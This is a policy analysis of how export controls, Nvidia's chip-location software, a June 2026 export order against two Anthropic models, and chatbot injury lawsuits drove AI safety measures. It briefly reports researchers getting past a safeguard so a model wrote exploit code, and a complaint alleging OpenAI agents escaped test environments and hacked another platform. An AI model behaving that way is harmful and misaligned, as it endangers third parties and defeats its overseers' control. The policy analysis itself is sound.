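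The industry's main objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could of course track the chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the report.

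Nvidia's later actions support him. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, has been generally available since May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that a program on the customer's servers reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication delays to estimate the chips' location. On Nvidia's two newest generations, it can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine. The H200, the most advanced chip that BIS has been willing to license for China, belongs to an older generation and lacks this check.

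On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections. But the company has given no start date, so for neoclouds that do not yet use the software, the requirement has only been announced. TechRadar also found no stated penalty for refusing (*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

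By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, but it was not yet law. It was likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but individual provisions can still be removed. In 2025 a measure to give American buyers priority in purchasing AI chips was removed from the bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

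### What the licences leave alone

Export rules have covered a data centre's security, its customers and the location of its chips. None of the conditions described here concerns whether a developer tests a model for dangerous skills, trains it to refuse harmful requests or checks that it behaves as intended. A Malaysian company with honest customers and well-guarded chips could therefore, without breaching its licence, use those chips to train a model that helps anyone make a pathogen.

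This omission makes sense because the controls are meant to keep computing power from particular countries and users. Licensing officers also have no staff or method for judging how a model behaves. Export rules can extend beyond chips to the models trained on them, but BIS has used them only to control who gets those models. The H200 terms restrict who may receive weights trained on the exported chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the November rule requires a licence when remote access is used to train or supply models for companies in the listed countries.

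### Licences or self-protection?

Customer screening remained after the diffusion rule was withdrawn, and it became stricter. Physical security remained in the H200 terms only as a description, and the general licence for advanced weights disappeared. Because the rule was withdrawn before data centres had to comply, there is little evidence of which measures they would have kept. Some may have upgraded early, but they had other reasons to do so, since chips are valuable enough to steal and customers want their data protected. Developers also have a commercial reason to guard weights that were very expensive to train. In the decision rule, the firm's own benefit b could therefore justify much of this security without any licence.

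Location checks are different, because Nvidia gets paid for a chip wherever it ends up. Its customers may want software that monitors their machines, which could explain why Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence when no rule required it. But demand does not explain why Nvidia made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds, since those that wanted it could already have it. Nvidia's requirement came 11 days after the new export rule and the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to be questioned in the House. The software also lets customers prove where their chips are during BIS audits, so it serves the purpose of the pending bill.

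The scandal is a serious alternative explanation. Huang had resigned for 11 days in November over a personal scandal linked to a customer under investigation for export violations. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the affair. Nvidia may have wanted to repair its reputation as much as to prepare for a law. Either way, pressure from Washington led to a measure that an export official can check.

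## The export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law against two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after researchers found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 returned two and a half weeks later with a stricter safety classifier. Export law doesn't mention classifiers, and none of the conditions on chip exports concerned how a model behaves.

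### From release to return

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public, and its classifiers block many requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defending software against attack. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

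The researchers who got past the safeguard worked for Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Their findings reached the government within days. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, including its own foreign employees. News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. By midnight the company had disabled both models worldwide.

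Two weeks of intensive talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. It was still coordinating with officials over which other Glasswing members could have Mythos 5, though it no longer needed a licence.

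### Why a rule about nationality cut off everyone

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Other departments review ordinary licence applications, but the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that this letter had gone through no such review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

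The order covered people inside the United States because of the rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows a controlled blueprint to a French colleague in the same office has exported it to France under this rule. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

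Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because the French colleague's address looks like any other in Texas. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, adds that people can disguise their location and that AI services don't ask new users for their nationality. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not check all its users' citizenship in that time, so it shut out Americans too.

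### Is serving a model an export?

Rozenshtein thought the government's legal authority was plausible but said it depended on what the government was controlling. Model weights are the easiest case, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on weights would therefore affect only foreign employees who handle them, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguard. BIS was not enforcing class 4E091, its existing control on advanced weights.

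A model's answers could also be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers such answers, because a missile design is equally dangerous whether a person or a model wrote it. It describes tests in which models from four American developers each produced information that arms export rules would probably control. A developer could be liable even if the user tricked the model, because civil penalties for export violations do not require fault. This argument would support limits on particular kinds of answers, but Lutnick's letter applied to the two models as a whole.

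The order therefore depended on the broadest claim, that letting someone use a model over the internet exports the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions that claim. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access does not count as one. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might train a copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

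The regulation that Lutnick cited also fits his order poorly. It concerns military intelligence users from a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian nurse.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. The order's legal weaknesses made no practical difference to Anthropic in June because a lawsuit takes months, as Anthropic knew from its dispute with the Pentagon. Keeping the models on in the meantime would have risked criminal penalties.

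### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic gave its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

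Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

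Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but don't prove that the same technique would have failed on harder tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, but the company had a large financial interest in that conclusion. The government did not publish evidence for its account. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

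Anthropic and the government may also have been applying different standards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes a narrower standard, under which a model is controlled only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, from a broader one that covers any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's argument relies on the narrower standard. There is a serious case for the broader one, because a capability can't be taken back once it has spread, and officials can apply the standard without knowing what every other model can do. But it would cover nearly every advanced model, and the government did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could do the same things.

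This selective treatment suggests that distrust of Anthropic played a part. The official who accused the company of "recklessness" was complaining about its response to the government, and Anthropic was still fighting its designation as a supply chain risk. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one model and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

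### What Anthropic installed and what it promised

The table separates what was working when Fable 5 returned from what Anthropic had still to deliver.

| Measure | Status at the beginning of July | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier for the reported technique | Running | CAISI, which tested it. Users notice when it blocks them |
| Public channel for reporting bypasses | Launched with Fable 5's return | Anyone who submits a report |
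| Round-the-clock monitoring of those reports | Team being formed | Mainly Anthropic |
| Earlier government access to models and safeguards | Promised, as an expansion of existing tests | The government |
| Fast reports to government on bypasses and misuse | Promised | The government, in part |
| Staff and computing power for joint research | Promised | The government |
| Common scale for the severity of bypasses | Draft proposal | Anyone, once published |

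Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how well it blocks other ways past the safeguards. The company also admits that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5 receives a million coding requests a day, 100 of which use the technique, and the classifier stops 99 of them. If it also stops an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, about 5,000 of them go to the weaker Opus 4.8, or roughly 50 for every attempt it stops. That would be worthwhile if each attempt could lead to a serious attack, but not if Anthropic is right that the technique helped only with routine defensive work.

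Anthropic had made a similar trade-off before the order. It builds a "safety margin" into its classifiers by having them also block requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model. In the company's view, every bypass reported by the end of June reached only into this margin. It was more worried about a universal bypass, which would unlock a range of harmful behaviour, and said nobody had found one.

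Anthropic is drafting the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It resembles the scoring system that security specialists use for ordinary software flaws, and has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
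| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

A common scale would let a developer and an official discuss the same bypass without starting from words like "minor" and "cyber weapon". It would also build Anthropic's argument into the score, because the first criterion compares a bypass with what other tools can do. The June proposal did not say how to combine the four scores or what total should lead a government to act.

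Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments in broader terms: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

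Outsiders have had little way to tell whether Anthropic has kept these promises, because most of them involve confidential dealings with the government. CAISI is the obvious body to report on the early tests, but it stopped publishing its research over the summer, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The early access Anthropic offered in June mostly continued an existing arrangement. CAISI's parent institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release.

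### The executive order and its unpublished framework

The government had announced a gentler procedure only ten days before Lutnick's letter. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

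An earlier draft set the review period at 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that Sacks welcomed the change to 30 days because developers could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a release. The shorter period brings the cost of taking part, c in the decision rule, close to zero, but it also gives testers less time to find faults. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short and that important developers may decline to take part.

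R Street and Spencer Fane both see a conflict between the letter to Anthropic and the executive order's rejection of mandatory licensing. The policies do conflict, but the legal conflict is weaker. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing scheme, which does not remove powers the Commerce Department already has under export law.

In early August a White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

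Keeping the test questions secret is as defensible here as it is for GSA's benchmarks, and there is the added risk that attackers could learn from published questions. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify, because developers can't prepare for a procedure they haven't seen, so it can influence only the companies that officials choose to tell about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

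CAISI was poorly equipped to do more testing. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the reporting arrangement will politicise the centre's findings, while others think it could bring more influence and money.

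The White House has since put more weight on a separate voluntary accord, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6: a request without an order

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 received partial clearance, OpenAI released a preview of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. No export order applied to the model, but OpenAI had agreed to limit the release at the administration's request. It planned to make the model more widely available in the following weeks. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, by Gold, quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

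OpenAI's agreement to a restricted release is weak evidence that the government can get one without export law. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its two best models overnight, and it could assume that the same might happen to GPT-5.6. Kessler made the threat nearly explicit in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary process. If OpenAI had accepted such a request before 12 June, that would be much better evidence that asking is enough.

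Developers also restrict releases without being asked. In April, Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking skills too risky for general release. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards. Anthropic's own benefit, b, was evidently high enough to justify staged releases and strict classifiers, although it may also have been trying to satisfy officials who were then drafting the executive order.

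Anthropic might eventually have fixed the reported bypass without the order, since it regularly updates its classifiers. But it considered the finding minor, and the fix annoyed customers, so it would have had good reason to wait for a more precise classifier. The order probably made the company act sooner and accept more false alarms.

Anthropic's classifier addressed what officials had complained about, and CAISI could test it by running the reported technique against it. The text of export law does not explain why Anthropic chose it. A rule about foreign nationals should favour identity checks, but neither Lutnick's three commitments nor Anthropic's list of changes includes one. Export law mattered mainly because it put the worldwide income from Anthropic's two best models at risk, which is the stake, s. With that much to lose, almost any measure officials asked for would have been worth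 its cost to the company, whether or not it made the model safer.

The government could apply this pressure only because Anthropic ran the models itself and could switch them off. If Anthropic had published the weights, people abroad would already have had copies that it could not recall.

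## Lawsuits over chatbots and the protections for minors that followed

Lawsuits for damages follow an injury, while purchasing and export officials can set terms before anyone gets hurt. Since 2024, dozens of families have sued AI companies in the United States over deaths and other harm that they blame on chatbots. Two of those companies, Character.AI and OpenAI, have introduced parental controls, age checks and other protections for minors over the same period. Regulators and legislators were also pressing for such protections, so the effect of the lawsuits is hard to isolate.

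### What a claimant must prove

According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the families rely on old legal doctrines, including strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. A wrongful-death claim lets relatives sue over a death, but they still have to show that carelessness or a faulty product caused it.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Usual defence |
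|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused the injury | Nobody could have foreseen the injury |
| Design defect | The design made the product unsafe and caused the injury, even if the company was careful | A safer design would have spoiled the product, or the user misused it |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger that users would not expect, and a warning would have prevented the injury | The danger was obvious, or nobody would have heeded a warning |

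In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote the test for carelessness as a formula. A company is negligent to omit a precaution if

B < P·L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the injury it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. If a $2 million filter would remove a 10% chance of a $30 million loss, it would save $3 million on average, so a careful company would install it. If every injured person sued and recovered the full loss, the filter would also save the company an average of $3 million in damages, so a company that considered only its own finances would install it too.

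Many states require a claimant alleging a design defect to identify a reasonable alternative design. The claimant's burden is lighter in California, where the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. The jury still considers whether a safer version was feasible. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, allege that OpenAI already used blocking technology to stop requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

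Demanding a feature that already exists is much easier than demanding one that researchers have yet to invent, so design-defect law favours blocks, age limits and alerts over open-ended research. Warnings cost even less, because a company can add one without changing the model.

An identifiable victim makes it easier to prove causation. A timestamped chat log records what the user and the chatbot wrote, so a jury can read the exchange that preceded a death. A judge can also tailor an order to the person at risk. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her.

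### Garcia and Raine

Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with one of them. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had close ties to the company.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead on 21 May 2025. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. On free speech, she said only that she was not prepared to call the chatbot's output protected speech at that stage. Her ruling was narrower than the headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) suggests.

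The judge also kept the founders in the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, considered this especially notable for future suits. Founders who may have to pay damages themselves have more reason to listen to their safety staff.

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The agreement in principle covered suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective, so other developers did not learn which protections would have been enough.

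The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility, and its court filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, blames Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The San Francisco Superior Court (2026) grouped the Raines' suit with others after a hearing in January 2026. The group had 12 suits in February, and in July the families' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

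By 1 December the group had reached 33, and the two sides still disagreed over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If it is a service, strict product liability does not apply, and the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

### What the companies introduced, and when

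The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's owner and OpenAI, to explain how they tested for harm to children. The inquiry was a study, and the FTC did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

California's SB 243, signed a month later, regulates companion chatbots directly. Operators must publish and follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time to take a break. They must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation,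 whichever is greater.

| Date | Suits, regulators and legislators | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | | Character.AI offers parents weekly activity reports |
| May 2025 | Conway lets Garcia's case proceed | |
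| August 2025 | The Raines sue (26th) | OpenAI describes planned safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | FTC inquiry (11th); parents testify in the Senate (16th) | OpenAI announces age prediction (16th) and launches parental controls (29th) |
| October 2025 | SB 243 signed (13th); senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors (28th) | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for minors (29th) |
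| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's ban takes effect (25th) |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect (1st); Garcia settlement (7th) | OpenAI begins to roll out age prediction (20th) |

OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or switch off features such as voice. Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs of serious distress. OpenAI also uses age prediction software, which works without a parent's involvement. It estimates a user's age from patterns such as the times of day they are active, and applies the stricter settings if the user appears to be under 18. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age.

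### How much credit the suits deserve

The Raine lawsuit had less influence on crisis referral than on the other protections. In an August 2025 post, OpenAI said ChatGPT already referred users in crisis to help, but admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

The lawsuits probably had more influence on OpenAI's parental controls. Among other things, the Raines asked the court to order age verification, parental controls, alerts to parents, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Within five months OpenAI had introduced some version of the first three, though it estimates most users' ages instead of verifying them. In that time it announced neither the automatic cut-off, which would interrupt adults who want to talk, nor the audits, which could produce evidence for future plaintiffs.

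SB 243 explains the details of the protections less well, because it requires neither parental controls nor age prediction. Its duties towards minors apply only to users whom the operator knows to be minors, which gives operators a reason not to find out how old their users are. OpenAI introduced age prediction anyway, so something other than the text of SB 243 must have outweighed that reason.

Character.AI's ban looks more like a response to politics. It closely matches the bill that senators had introduced the day before, although the company must have started planning the change earlier. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, but it was still defending the lawsuits, and its lawyers would hardly have wanted it to name them as a reason. The company also had fairly little to lose from the ban, since its chief executive said minors made up less than a tenth of users.

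The victims' ages are a further reason for doubt. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five early wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, three of which concern adults aged 23, 26 and 48. A company that cared only about damages would have protected troubled adults about as carefully as teenagers. But the most visible new protections were for minors, who were also the politicians' focus.

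The suits did help create the political pressure, however. Garcia campaigned for SB 243, and she and Adam Raine's father both testified in the Senate. Liability therefore probably had a large influence on the timing and design of OpenAI's controls, and a smaller, mostly indirect influence on Character.AI's ban. It had this effect before any verdict, through the expected cost of the suits and the publicity around them.

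### Whether the protections work

Independent tests have been few and small. In October 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, got around OpenAI's parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. Age prediction could in principle close this gap, because it does not depend on a link to a parent's account, but it needs some history of use before it can reliably estimate the age of a new account's user.

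Users have evaded stronger measures by opening new accounts. OpenAI banned an 18-year-old in British Columbia in June 2025 after its systems flagged her account for planning gun violence. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after she allegedly killed eight people in and around the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 (WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)).

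One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, after all these protections had been introduced. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claims that ChatGPT knew his age and that nobody alerted them after he asked it about ending his life, 23 days before his death. They want OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe. These are allegations, and a single case cannot show how often the protections fail. If the account is accurate, though, the alerts OpenAI had adopted did not reach a family that needed one.

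State governments have begun to treat weak protections as a wrong in themselves. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the measures that the states call a façade, including the app's age rating and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research. Such suits make it riskier for companies to adopt a measure only on paper, but they could also lead companies to promise less.

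### When a repair counts as evidence

A company that improves its product after a death may worry that the jury will treat the improvement as an admission of fault. In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from using a later improvement to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. They can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. If Garcia's case had gone to trial, her lawyers could not have offered the ban on open-ended chat as proof that the earlier app was defective.

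California's narrower rule governs the Raines' suit and the others grouped with it in San Francisco. It excludes later repairs only as proof of negligence or other culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that the rule does not cover strict product liability. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a dangerous product unrepaired just because the repair could be used as evidence, since it would then face many more claims.

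If ChatGPT counts as a product, the Raines could therefore cite OpenAI's parental controls to the jury as evidence for their design-defect claim. OpenAI launched the controls within five weeks of the suit despite this risk, which supports the court's reasoning.

### Can testing become a liability?

Rule 407 covers the repair, but many courts do not extend it to the investigation that led to it. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) warns that discovery can reach a company's design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, even if the company eventually wins. Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) describes a copyright case in which a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chat logs.

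Car makers have long known that such documents can hurt them in court. In a California case over a burning Ford Pinto, jurors heard that Ford's own crash tests had exposed the danger of its fuel tank. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and come on top of compensation for the victim. The judge cut this to $3.5 million.

The victims in the Tumbler Ridge suits use OpenAI's own monitoring in a similar way. They allege that safety staff judged the flagged conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that executives responsible for the company's public image overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. Without the monitoring, OpenAI would not have flagged the conversations, and the victims would have had much less evidence to show a jury.

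Critics of broad discovery conclude that it will lead companies to test less. A hypothetical example shows when this is likely. A company expects ten suits over a product, each for $5 million, and would lose 30% of them. A $1 million study would find the danger. If the company ignored the result, it would lose 60% of the suits. If it repaired the product, it would face half as many suits and still lose 30% of them.

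| Choice | Study and repair | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not test | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Test and ignore the result | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Test and make a $4 million repair | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Test and make a $10 million repair | 11 | 7.5 | 18.5 |

The company tests if it expects the repair to be cheap. If it expects the repair to be expensive, it is better off not testing, even though the study and repair would together cost $11 million and prevent $25 million of harm. Discovery therefore discourages testing mainly in companies that don't expect to act on the results.

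Ignorance is no defence, however, if the company should have known of the danger. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. If juries count the lack of a study against the company, and it loses half of its cases as a result, not testing costs $25 million on average, and even the expensive repair becomes the better choice.

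This reply works best for dangers that others have already documented. After several widely reported suicides, no chatbot company can plausibly claim that it could not have foreseen another. For a new danger, a claimant would have to prove what a study would have found, often without access to the model. Punitive damages also usually depend on what the company actually knew, so a company that avoids studying a danger still gets some protection.

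There is no good evidence of how many studies companies have abandoned for this reason, and OpenAI has published some research that could hurt it in court. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that is more than a million people a week. A claimant could cite the figure to show that harm was foreseeable. Instead of abandoning risky studies, a company could run them through its lawyers in the hope that legal privilege keeps them out of court. It could still use the results to fix its own product, but other developers would learn nothing from them.

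### Harm without a claimant

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly someone has to respond. Private insurance works best for simple risks with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and insurers have begun to try out cover for chatbot errors. It works worst for slow, diffuse harm with many causes. The same is largely true of liability. If chatbots made millions of people slightly worse at judging evidence, nobody could prove that a particular company had caused a particular loss.

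Unprecedented harm is also hard to sue over, because a jury can hardly call an injury foreseeable if nothing like it has happened, and claimants cannot point to an existing safer design. A catastrophe may bankrupt the company or leave no functioning court to sue it in, so preventing it would save the company little in damages.

Some recent suits try to proceed without an injured claimant. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In November a group of nonprofits sued five AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They sued under California's unfair competition law, which allows court orders but not damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the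 Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform.

Before a judge considers the danger, the nonprofits must show that they have themselves lost money or property, which this law requires of private parties who sue. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes count the resources it spends responding to a threat as such a loss, but applying that ruling to a request to halt a whole industry would extend it considerably.

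Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a different solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would have courts award punitive damages for near misses, meaning cases where an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. The company would pay while it still has money, for a risk that nobody could make it pay for afterwards. In its simplest form, the award is

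D = p·H / q

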